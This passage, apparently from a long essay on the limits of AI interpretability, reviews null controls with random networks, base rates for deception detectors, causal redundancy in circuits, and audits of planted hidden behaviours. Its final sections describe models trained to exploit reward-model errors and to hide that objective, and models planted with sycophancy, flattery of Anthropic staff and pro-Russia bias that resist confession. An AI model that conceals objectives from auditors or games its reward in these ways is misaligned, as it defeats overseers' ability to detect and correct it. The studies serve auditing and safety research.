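Other scientists have concluded from the study that researchers should try out their methods on systems they already understand. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) recommends this for tinnitus research, even if the test systems are trivial. Grace Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that neuroscientists have little evidence that their usual tools work and should test them on artificial networks, which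 at least roughly resemble biological ones. But these networks lack the chip's main advantage, because nobody has a textbook account of a large trained network to check the answers against.

### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

The patterns researchers find in trained networks support the reply about gradual learning only if untrained networks lack them. Méloux and colleagues gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of the language model BERT whose weights were random, so it had learned nothing about English. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations still correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative. A simple probe also predicted this better than chance on sentences that weren't used to train it. Méloux and colleagues present these results as interpretability's equivalent of the dead salmon scan.

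Their remedy is a null control. The researcher applies the same method to many copies of the network with random weights, and counts how many of them score at least as well as the trained network. If there are B random copies and r of them do so, the probability of getting a result this good from random computation is estimated as

p = (1 + r) / (B + 1)

If none of the 20 random copies matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or 4.8%, just below the usual 5% threshold. If one does, p rises to 9.5%.

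Méloux and colleagues tried this on three kinds of probe, using 20 random copies each time:

- For positive and negative reviews, with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing. No layer was significantly better than the random copies.
- For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers of BERT beat the random copies.
- For the locations of places, they used a small model called Pythia-160m and kept the trained vectors that represent each token, randomising only the layers above. The trained model's final layers clearly did better than the random ones.

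Only some of the findings hold up under the control. The result for reviews is weaker than it looks, because a layer fails if even one of the 20 random copies does well. The trained model's advantage also grew in the later layers, so BERT may well have learned something about sentiment that this test was too small to confirm.

The comparison with the salmon is also a little unfair, because a dead fish can't process photographs, whereas a network with random weights does process its input. The word "wonderful" always starts as the same vector. Random layers turn this into another vector, which varies with the surrounding words but still carries traces of the original. A probe can learn that these traces go with positive reviews. The activations would then contain information about sentiment even though the network hadn't learned to work it out. Shuffling the labels wouldn't expose the mistake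 of concluding that it had, because a probe trained on shuffled labels would do no better than chance and the original finding would look sound.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found the same problem with sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of them with random weights. A language model then described what each feature responded to, and the researchers scored each description by how well it distinguished tokens that activated the feature from tokens that didn't. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random models. The autoencoders' reconstructions were often similar in quality too.

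Heap and colleagues also ran a version in which every token got a new random vector each time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. This supports the defence that random networks preserve structure from the text, since the readable features nearly vanished once that structure was gone. They accept that an autoencoder might faithfully describe the simple computation in a random network. They leave open whether random networks only preserve the structure or also add to it.

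One difference was that the trained models' features responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, as we'd expect if the features represented more abstract concepts, while features in random models kept responding to one token or a few. A random network could therefore contain a feature for the word "expert", but a feature that responds to many ways of expressing authority would be better evidence of learning. Heap and colleagues call for measures of this abstractness because the usual scores don't measure it.

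Some studies have found clearer differences between trained and random networks. In earlier work on a one-layer transformer, scores for descriptions separated the two, and Heap and colleagues saw a larger gap in their smallest models than in their largest. In chess, autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues think this could be because a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, doesn't correspond to a rare token the way many language concepts do.

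In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They trained autoencoders on activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3, but kept some parts of each autoencoder at or near their random starting values. These autoencoders scored nearly as well as ordinary ones on standard tests.

| Test | Partly random autoencoder | Ordinary autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
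| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model through features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The most lenient version was only partly random. Each feature's direction could move up to about 37 degrees from its starting direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8), which is enough to learn a good deal. The result still counts heavily against using these scores as proof that an autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses. The autoencoder's design also matters. In the same paper's test on artificial data, one design recovered 43% of the known features, while the other three recovered less than 10%.

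The experiment with Texas and California is much less vulnerable to such doubts, since a network with random weights would not name the right capital after a swap. But many published findings consist of a readable feature or an accurate probe, and a comparison with random networks seems the least we should require for those. Méloux and colleagues themselves call it "a very low bar". We can't use it to establish that a model uses the information a probe has found, or to choose between competing explanations of the same trained network.

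### What a medical scan needs

A doctor who gets a positive result from a test has to consider how common the disease is. The same would apply to the check-ups that Amodei hopes for. Suppose a detector catches 95% of deceptive outputs and gives false alarms on 1% of honest ones, and that 1 output in 1,000 is deceptive. Out of 100,000 outputs:

1. 100 are deceptive, and the detector flags 95 of them.
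2. 99,900 are honest, and the detector flags 999 of them.
3. There are 1,094 alarms, and 95 of them are correct, which is about 9%.

If half of the outputs were deceptive, as they might be in a test dataset, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. If only 1 in 1,000 outputs is deceptive, the false alarm rate has to be below 0.1% for even half of the alarms to be correct.

Such a detector could still be useful. Someone looking for deceptive outputs would have to check 1,094 outputs instead of 100,000, and could investigate each one by running the model again with changes, which a doctor can't do with a patient. A second detector with the same error rates and independent mistakes would also flag about 90 of the 95 deceptive outputs and 10 of the 999 honest ones, so about 90% of the outputs flagged by both would be deceptive. However, two probes trained on the same examples are unlikely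 to make independent mistakes.

Amodei's check-up would look for a tendency in the model, so it could also pool many outputs. If every output were honest, we'd expect 1,000 false alarms in 100,000 outputs, give or take about 31. The 1,094 alarms in the example are three times that margin above 1,000, which is fairly strong evidence that something is wrong, even though hardly any single alarm can be trusted. But pooling works only if we know the false-alarm rate precisely. If it were 1.1% instead of 1%, a completely honest model would produce about 1,100 alarms.

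Measuring the false-alarm rate that precisely is hard. If a detector gives two false alarms on 200 honest outputs, the estimate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. In the example above, the share of alarms that are correct could then be anywhere from about 3% to more than 40%. Méloux and colleagues compare interpretability results without a stated uncertainty to a clinical trial without confidence intervals, which nobody would trust. Google DeepMind's plain probe scored 0.999, but that score measures how well the probe ranks prompts, not its false-alarm rate at any particular threshold.

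Researchers also check medical tests against confirmed cases, such as tumours that surgeons have removed. Whether a model's false statement was a lie depends on what the model represented as true at the time, which is what the scan is meant to detect. Researchers can create known cases by instructing a model to lie or training it to hide something, but these may differ from deception that nobody planned, just as volunteers who pretend to steal a ring differ from a defendant facing prison.

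Doctors can apply a test to new patients because human bodies are so alike. A detector calibrated on one language model carries over even better to identical copies of that model, but its error rates may be quite different for the developer's next model. A direction in one model's activations generally has no fixed counterpart in another's, so researchers would have to refit the detector and measure its error rates again. They might also have to do this after further training of the same model.

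### Neuroscientists who find the comparison useful

Neuroscientists still work on artificial networks despite these differences. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) argues that many neuroscience methods are highly relevant to interpretability and that many ideas remain untried. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* reports that Lindsay proposed at a 2023 workshop that the fields merge. She thought neuroscience would benefit the most, since it still lacks a general theory of the brain.

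Research by Katharina Dobs and colleagues, described in the same article, illustrates what neuroscientists can gain. Brain scans show that some areas of the visual cortex respond more to faces than to other things, but not whether people are born with this specialisation or learn it. Dobs's team trained a network to recognise 450 types of object and the faces of 1,700 celebrities. Disabling some units made it worse at either faces or objects but not both, so it had developed specialised parts that nobody had built in. The team then trained a network to categorise food, expecting no specialisation because nobody had found any in the brain. The network specialised anyway, and other researchers have since found areas specialised for food in the human brain.

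Nobody could do this experiment on people, because it involved controlling everything the network had seen and disabling exactly the units the researchers chose. The results show that learning could be enough to produce specialisation, though they don't prove that human babies learn to specialise in the same way. They also led to a prediction about food that turned out to be more accurate than the researchers' own.

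Lindsay's work on an image network shows that a neuron can respond very selectively and still have no part in the answer, which is a reason for caution in both fields. Her team found neurons that fired only when particular objects were present, much like the Jennifer Aniston neurons. But when the team traced the flow of information, it turned out that the network's success at recognising objects didn't depend on these neurons.

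Olah made the case for collaboration in a talk at Cosyne 2026, a large conference on computational neuroscience. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist's account, reports his argument that language models are easier to study than brains, so if we can't understand them we probably can't understand the brain either. It agrees with him but suggests he misjudged his audience, which mostly wanted to know about animals. It answers "no" to the old questions of whether a biologist can understand a radio and whether a neuroscientist can understand a microprocessor, and "Maybe?" to the same question about a chatbot.

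The Transmitter's *Trading places* is more pessimistic, but still considers the exchange very valuable, if only because it reveals the limits of both fields' tools. It warns that an intervention can attribute a function to the wrong part of a network, and that researchers can sometimes change an output in a specific way by editing weights outside the part they had identified. In the worst case, the number of interventions needed to understand a circuit fully also grows exponentially with its size. Twenty components have about a million possible subsets to silence, and forty have about a trillion, so even researchers who can run any ablation have to choose a tiny fraction of them.

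## Is there one mechanism to find, and does it hold on other inputs?

Researchers can't silence every combination of a model's components, so they usually start by silencing one component at a time. This can miss a cause completely, as in the earlier case of two attention heads, A and B, that each carry the expert's choice of X to the position where the model answers. Suppose a later component responds only to the stronger of their two signals, so when one head is active the other adds nothing. The table gives the logit of the right option minus the logit of X. This difference would be 4 if the prompt had a neutral sentence instead of the expert's.

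| Heads left working | Gap | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | −2 | X |
| A only | −2 | X |
| B only | −2 | X |
| Neither | 4 | Right option |

Removing either head alone changes nothing, but removing both changes the gap by 6, which is the whole effect of the sentence.

### Causes that a search can miss

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this failure to the definition of a cause used in most interpretability experiments. These experiments count something as a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. By this definition neither throw caused the bottle to break, which is hard to accept. Philosophers call this overdetermination, or preemption if Suzy's rock hits first and Billy's would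 have shattered the bottle a moment later.

Language models contain backups of the second kind. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion parameters as it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance by its direct effect and its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer, with the other layers unchanged. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with one from another prompt and let the later layers change in response. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because losing a layer should also harm the layers that depend on it, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

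The reason was that later layers compensated for part of the loss. In one example, when the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more than usual. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. For the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the loss, so a layer that directly adds 2 to the logit would seem to contribute only 0.6. McGrath and colleagues named the effect after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

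This model learned such backups without dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and that other researchers had suspected was the cause. McGrath and colleagues speculate that ordinary training occasionally breaks components, which would make backups useful.

They also ask whether the component responsible for the answer is the layer that produced it or the layers that would have produced it otherwise. If the question is why the model gave this answer, the responsible component seems to be the layer that produced it, just as Suzy's rock broke the bottle even though Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed. A developer who wants to prevent the answer has to deal with the backup layers too.

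Mueller expects a one-at-a-time search to find the active component in such cases and miss its backup. The search finds the active component only because the backup compensates partially; a perfect backup would hide both. He concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The contributions of different components usually add up, so removing one has some effect. Heads A and B are therefore an extreme case, but a milder form of the problem would still make a cause look weaker than it is.

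One remedy he recommends is to add causes as well as remove them. If we copy head A's activation from the run with the expert sentence into a run with the neutral sentence, the gap falls from 4 to −2. Copying head B's activation instead has the same effect, so this test finds both heads.

Patching can also show that a component whose removal has no effect was unused. Aswal and colleagues had found that small models that reason in vectors could do a graph task just as well without the vectors. The vectors might have been unused, or they might have been one of two sufficient causes. To test this, the researchers ran the model on a prompt with a different answer and inserted the vectors from the original run. On the graph task, this restored almost none of the original answer, so redundancy is an unlikely explanation. On arithmetic, inserting all the vectors together restored more of the original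 answer than any other patch in several of the models.

A search that keeps only the components whose removal changes the final answer can also miss steps in a causal chain that we need to follow what happened. In another of Hall's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker would have died without ducking and wouldn't have ducked without the boulder, but would have survived if there had been no boulder.

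Mueller found a gap of this kind in a published circuit for continuing a numbered list with "4". The circuit included a feature for the next item in a sequence but didn't show how the model had arrived at it. When he looked for causes of that feature instead of the answer, he found features for particular numbers, which fed features for lists of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences. Such searches also turn up irrelevant features, such as one for numbers in citations.

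### Counting the explanations of a small network

Even a complete search may find several explanations with no way to choose between them, which is a more basic problem than missing a cause. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their main example had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of the inputs is true.

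Many researchers first look for a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues tested this approach by trying every possible circuit in the network, deleting everything else and checking whether what remained still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. They then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

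Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for its variables in the network. There are many ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether either input is true without the other. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms by swapping intermediate values between runs, as in causal abstraction. They found that 159 ways of matching the algorithms to neurons passed every swap, including at least one for each algorithm.

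Some of the rival readings can come from reducing a neuron's range of values to true or false. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, so its value is 0 if both are false, 1 if one is true and 2 if both are. If we count any value above 0 as "true", the neuron is an OR gate. If we count only 2 as "true", it is an AND gate. We know exactly what this neuron computes, and the two readings conflict only because each leaves out part of the computation. Some of the 45,543 readings may therefore reflect the limits of describing a network in logic gates more than any real uncertainty about what the network computes.

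The circuit test was also lenient, because a circuit passed if it could do the task by itself. Gao and colleagues, who trained sparse transformers to be readable, also checked that performance collapsed without the circuit. Two circuits that have no parts in common and can each do the task alone would both fail that check, because removing one leaves the other. The check would not distinguish between circuits that share their essential parts and differ in a few optional ones. Méloux and colleagues considered choosing the simplest circuit but found that this did not single out one explanation either. They doubt we should reject an entirely different explanation because it has one more node.

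The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. The median network had 38 circuit readings with two neurons in each hidden layer and about 910,000 with five. The median number of algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one algorithm match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The counts are too low, because the researchers left out the larger circuits to keep the search manageable.

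This trend may not carry over to language models. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A network that has more to do may have less room for redundant circuits, and a language model has to do many things. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones still had many explanations. Méloux and colleagues could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 working circuits. Each of these, combined with the unchanged earlier layers, is a working circuit for the full network.

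Méloux and colleagues suggest that people who need an explanation only to predict or control a network can accept that many explanations exist, but those who want the one true explanation need stricter tests, such as having to justify leaving out each component that the explanation ignores. They admit that results from toy networks may not carry over to language models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why.

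### A theorem about unrestricted maps

In causal abstraction, researchers need a map that states how each variable in the algorithm corresponds to the network's activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if this map can be as complicated as we like, as long as it is reversible. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network, provided that five conditions hold:

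1. We could in principle list all the possible inputs, as we could with all finite texts.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps of values that actual inputs produce, which are the swaps researchers normally test. The theorem's conditions are fairly mild. For example, the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding.

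Under these conditions, the map itself can do the computation we wanted to find in the network. The activations still distinguish every input, so the map can compute the value of the algorithm's variable from them. Each output is also produced by some setting of the activations, so the map can send each swap to a setting that gives the answer the algorithm predicts. We could then appear to find the sum b + c in a network that adds a and b first.

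The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that a search will find it from limited data, or that a map fitted to some inputs will work on others. Sutter and colleagues did find such maps, using sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other and an algorithm with a variable for the order of the names. With a flexible enough map, language models with random weights passed 100% of the swaps on examples held back from the search. The experiment went beyond the theorem, which assumes that a model can do the task, because these models could not do it at all.

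A high score is better evidence that a model has learned something when the map is restricted. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which pick out directions in the activations, as distributed alignment search does. Sutter and colleagues tracked a model with 410 million parameters through its training. It began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps, but a flexible map scored nearly 100% throughout, even before training started. A linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's ability and approached 100% only at the end.

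A linear map can find only what a model encodes linearly, and there is good evidence that models encode some concepts nonlinearly. More complicated maps could find these too, but then we need a principle for deciding how complicated is too complicated, and Sutter and colleagues think we don't have one. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

The same experiment suggests a partial answer, which is to use networks with random weights as a null control. The linear map would pass this control, but the flexible one would fail.

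### Patching through a dormant route

Even a linear map can be misleading. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, p and q. The value of p depends on whether the prompt contains the expert sentence, but no later part of the model uses it. The value of q is 0 in every ordinary run, but any other value would strongly affect later layers. The neutral prompt gives (0, 0) and the expert prompt gives (5, 0).

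A search for a direction that changes the answer when swapped might find (0.6, 0.8). The expert run's coordinate along this direction is 0.6 × 5 = 3, and the neutral run's is 0. The swap therefore adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) to the neutral run's activation, which becomes (1.8, 2.4). Later layers react to q, which is now 2.4, and the model answers X.

The swap changed the answer by opening a route through q that is dormant in ordinary runs, so it does not show where the model keeps the expert's choice, even though it appears to. Copying the whole activation instead would reveal this. That would give (5, 0), and the answer would not change, because nothing uses p.

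Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that such interventions can activate dormant routes and mislead researchers about the mechanism, a problem known as an interpretability illusion. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in defense of distributed alignment search, arguing among other things that its explanations still let us predict and manipulate the model. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute is resolved once both sides say what they want an explanation for.

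That seems right if we want to control the model, since a developer doesn't care whether the route was already in use. But Makelov's objection still applies if we want to know why the model gave a particular answer, because a route that was dormant during the original run cannot have produced it. Researchers who claim that a route produced an answer should at least check that the edited activation resembles ones that occur in ordinary runs, and that copying the whole activation has a similar effect.

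### The same task on different prompts

Several explanations may fit the prompts that researchers have tested but imply different things about other prompts. In their dead salmon paper, Méloux and colleagues argue that this is why so many interpretability findings fail to generalise. Arbitrary features of the method can determine which explanation a researcher finds, and they give no reason to expect that explanation to hold on new inputs. A simpler possibility is that the explanation is correct for the tested prompts, but the model does the same task differently on others.

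*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this by tracing a separate circuit for every prompt. The method starts from an attention head that attends to an earlier token. It lists how much each earlier component contributed to that attention, then removes the most important contributions one by one until the attention falls below a threshold. It treats the removed contributions as the causes of the head's attention and repeats the process for the heads that supplied them. The method therefore traces the causes of attention patterns, which attribution graphs take as given.

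The researchers used sentences in which one person gives something to another. They varied the order of the names and used 15 wordings. They then grouped the circuits by the share of connections they had in common. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to the order of the names, and the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, another small model, they fell into more groups, according to the wording.

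Here are two of the sentences they gave GPT-2:

- "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to"
- "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to"

The right answer is Kelly in one sentence and Justin in the other. The same attention head (head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero) moves the right name to the output in both, but it uses different signals to find the name. In the sentence about Jack and Kelly, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the head uses that mark. Justin is mentioned first, so the mark would not work there, and the head uses more general signs of parallel structure instead.

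An account based only on sentences of the Jack and Kelly type could be correct for those sentences and still be wrong for the others. If the model simply output the second name in the pair, it would complete the other sentence with "Daniel". Averaging over both types would hide the difference, because the same head matters in each.

Whether these count as two mechanisms or one depends on how closely we look. GPT-2 uses many of the same heads in both cases and mostly sends them the same signals. Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave a multilingual model sentences in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The components were largely the same across languages, but some signals were specific to one language, and more closely related languages shared more signals. They caution that with four languages this is only suggestive.

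The descriptions of the signals also deserve some caution, because language models both wrote and judged them. By the researchers' test, 63% of signals in GPT-2 had a description that fitted better than chance, but only 31% did in the larger Gemma 2. The method also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to send a signal, and it needs a threshold that the researchers set by a rule of thumb. Franco and colleagues give good reason to expect differences between prompts, but they traced only sentences that the model completed correctly, so their results don't show how the circuits differ when a model makes a mistake, such as following an expert who is wrong.

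### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Differences between prompts would matter less if we could tell from a model's internals whether a familiar mechanism will work on a new prompt. In 2025, Jing Huang and colleagues reported that internal causal mechanisms robustly predict how language models behave on inputs unlike those used to find them. Such a result would make an explanation useful beyond the original example. It is also compatible with there being more than one mechanism, because a variable can predict behaviour well even if other variables would too.

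A competition under way in 2026 sets a much harder version of the problem. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes to test whether researchers can tell when a model's correct answer to a mathematical olympiad problem rests on robust reasoning. The organisers rewrite each problem as a template so that they can produce many variants and see whether the model still solves them. In one template, the lengths of a triangle's sides can vary, and a short program calculates the right answer for any permitted values.

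Entrants receive a problem, a model that solved it and a type of change to the problem. They must predict whether the model will fail on most of the changed versions. The plan was to use 180 problems, half of them never published, and at least eight strong models. The final test would have 30 private problems, or about 240 combinations of problem and model.

The organisers tried two simple methods on one model with 8 billion parameters. A probe on the model's activations was right 58% of the time (±7.5 points), barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier that used signs of the model's confidence during its chain of thought did better, at 69% (±10 points). The organisers scheduled the final results for 1 December 2026.

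A high score in the competition would be valuable, but it might not show that the entrant understood how the models reason. The rules allow entrants to use any signal, including token probabilities. If a model tends to be less confident when its method is fragile, a classifier could use that confidence without identifying the method. The competition will give better evidence about mechanisms if entries that identify a specific step in the reasoning beat entries that measure confidence. Even then, the evidence would be limited, because there are only 30 problems and the combinations that share a problem are not independent tests.

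### From one word to a long run

GPT-2's choice between "Kelly" and "Justin" is a single word, but an AI agent may write thousands of words, use tools and react to the results before it takes the action we want to explain. Štefánik and colleagues describe much of current interpretability research as compelling case studies and localised analyses that are hard to generalise, and an agent's run differs greatly from the cases researchers have studied most closely.

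Existing methods are too slow to apply to every token. If an experienced user needs an hour or two to understand one attribution graph, a run of 5,000 tokens would take 5,000 to 10,000 hours. Concentrating on the important tokens helps, but the chance of explaining all of them falls as their number grows. Anthropic's researchers estimated a one-in-four chance of a satisfying explanation for their prompts. If a run depended on five tokens, and each independently had that chance, we would understand all five in about one in 1,000 runs.

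The experiments are also harder to interpret. When a researcher changes an activation early in a run, the model may write a different word, and everything after that can change as well. The researcher therefore has to compare many reruns with the change and many without it to measure its effect. Aswal and colleagues measured effects on more than one word by averaging the change in the model's predictions over its whole answer. That works for a short solution to an arithmetic problem, but two runs of an agent may soon differ too much to compare word by word, so it makes more sense to count how often the final action happens.

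An exact rerun may also be impossible. An agent that browses the web or deals with people depends on responses that the developer doesn't control and may not have recorded. To replay the run, the developer would need a copy of every response, and even that wouldn't show how a website would have responded if the agent had acted differently.

Still, a long run may have a short explanation. Suppose an agent deleted a file at step 40. When researchers restart it 100 times from just before step 12, it deletes the file in 10 runs. When they restart it 100 times from just after step 12, it deletes the file in 80. Something at step 12 made deletion much more likely, and a researcher could examine the model's activations there. The restarts locate a decisive step but don't show why the model took it. Sometimes researchers can explain much of a model's behavior from text alone, as in Google DeepMind's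 investigation of shutdown resistance.

### When rival explanations agree

Méloux and colleagues ask whether interpretability needs a unique explanation. They give the example of classical mechanics, where physicists can describe a moving object using either Lagrange's or Hamilton's version. The two versions start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions.

Users often don't need to know which of two competing explanations is right. Suppose one team says that head A makes the model follow the expert, because copying A's activation into a neutral run is enough to produce the answer X. Another team has the same evidence for head B. Both explanations imply that the model would have answered correctly if the prompt had contained the neutral sentence instead of the expert sentence. A user who wants to know whether the expert sentence made the difference can rely on that prediction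 without choosing between the teams, and can check it by running the model again.

The disagreement matters to a developer who plans to fix the problem by disabling head A. The first team's explanation suggests that this will work, but the second team's suggests that it won't. The model will still answer X because of head B. Non-uniqueness casts the most doubt on claims that a mechanism is the only one or that removing it will remove the behaviour.

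Predictions about new prompts may also be wrong. It is best to look for a prompt for which the rival explanations lead to different predictions. For example, researchers can attribute a suggestion to a student rather than an expert to test whether the model defers to experts or copies any suggestion.

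## Do internal tools help auditors find hidden causes?

An auditor who suspects a problem with a model usually has no list of rival explanations to compare. They first have to find out what the problem is, and if they find nothing, they may not know whether the model is fine or the search was poor. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives this as a reason not to evaluate methods on naturally arising misbehaviour, where the truth is often unknown and confounding factors are hard to control.

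Researchers test auditing methods on models in which they have planted a behaviour. They call these models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can count how often each method finds it.

### A game with a known cause

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game of this kind, played with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Developers often train a chatbot with the help of a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of a human judge. Anthropic's researchers invented 52 errors for reward models, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Haiku that reward models make these errors, and trained it to exploit 47 of them.

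The cause is known because Haiku also exploited the other five errors, which nobody had trained it to do. Forty-seven separate habits would not explain that. Only what Haiku had learned about reward models connected all 52 behaviours, so the researchers concluded that it had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from them. They also trained it not to admit to this objective.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three of them could also search a sample of its training data. After investigating freely for a time, each team learned of one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its root cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause.

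Of the four teams, only the three with training data succeeded. Their breakthrough was finding a very small part of the data that described the reward models' errors. They could then read the full list there, or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject. This result fits the idea that the data was crucial, but if access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was still a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without the data. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the teams.

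Auditors also found clues by questioning the model. It put chocolate in a sushi recipe and explained vaguely that this added depth of flavour. It rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors wrote the opening of what looked like a private note and let the model continue, it sometimes revealed that it was taking care not to mention reward models.

### What the sparse autoencoder added

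The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features from a sparse autoencoder, the tool that rewrites activations as a few readable features. One active feature responded to training documents about reward models' errors.

Anthropic's researchers were astonished, because the team seemed to have found information inside the model that its answers did not reveal. They then tried semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to that of a query and doesn't use the model's internals. Given the same sentence as a query, it found the same kind of documents equally well. Both the sentence and the documents are about unintended behaviour in AI systems, so the autoencoder may have only matched the topic.

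The autoencoder did better in a different test, which starts from a single strange answer, such as an omelette recipe that includes chocolate. Searching the training data with that recipe finds only more recipes. But the features active while the model writes it include some for reward models' errors as well as some for cooking. Anthropic reports that it switched the error features on and off and showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

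This search comes close to what someone needs to find the cause of one answer, because it doesn't require guessing the cause first and it ends with an intervention. But the researchers who ran it already knew the objective. An auditor who didn't would have to decide that a feature about reward models was more relevant than the ones about eggs. Anthropic concludes that the work doesn't show whether interpretability is valuable for audits in practice.

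### Thirteen sets of tools, 56 models

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an AI agent that could repeat the search thousands of times, and used 56 models instead of one.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The behaviours include giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, deferring to users who are wrong, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained four models for each behaviour, two on conversations in which an assistant behaved that way and two on documents that described the behaviour. They then trained both models in each pair not to confess, one more strongly than the other. Before this second stage of training, the document-trained models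 confessed in about 51% of tests and the conversation-trained ones in about 9%. The stronger training reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

The investigating agent was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one other tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. Each configuration had 16 runs on each model, or 896 runs in all.

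The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The three tools that improved on this most get the model to write outside its usual role, without reading its activations.

| Technique | Agent writes the prompts | A second model writes the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's reply | About 35% | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | About 35% | 53.2% |
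| Having the model continue plain text | About 35% | 58.0% |

Both columns show the same techniques. They were no better than chatting when the agent had to think of its own prompts, but they became the three best tools in the study when a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the responses.

Most of this gain came from the document-trained models. Plain-text continuation succeeded on these in 86.6% of runs after the weaker training against confession and 82.6% after the stronger. Since its overall success rate was 58%, its average on the conversation-trained models must have been about 31%. The hardest group was the conversation-trained models with the stronger training. No tool raised the agent's success rate on this group by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 lowered it.

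Five of the tools used the model's internals. Two steered the model by adding a direction to its activations, and one supplied features from a sparse autoencoder. The other two were the logit lens and activation oracles. The logit lens treats an activation from the middle of the network as if it were the final one and shows which words the model would then predict. Activation oracles are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. How much these tools helped on average depended on how the model was trained.

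| Model learned the behaviour from | Training against confession | Change in success with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Weaker | Almost none |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

Some individual effects were much larger than these averages. One behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, appeared only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. On the document-trained model with the weaker training, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles. The autoencoder listed features related to AI governance, which gave the agent a topic to ask about. But with two of the tools that used a second model to write prompts, the agent found the behaviour in 15 runs. None of the internal tools helped with the model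 that flattered Anthropic's researchers, while having the model write user messages worked in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. It wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed that up.

### Why an accurate tool may not help

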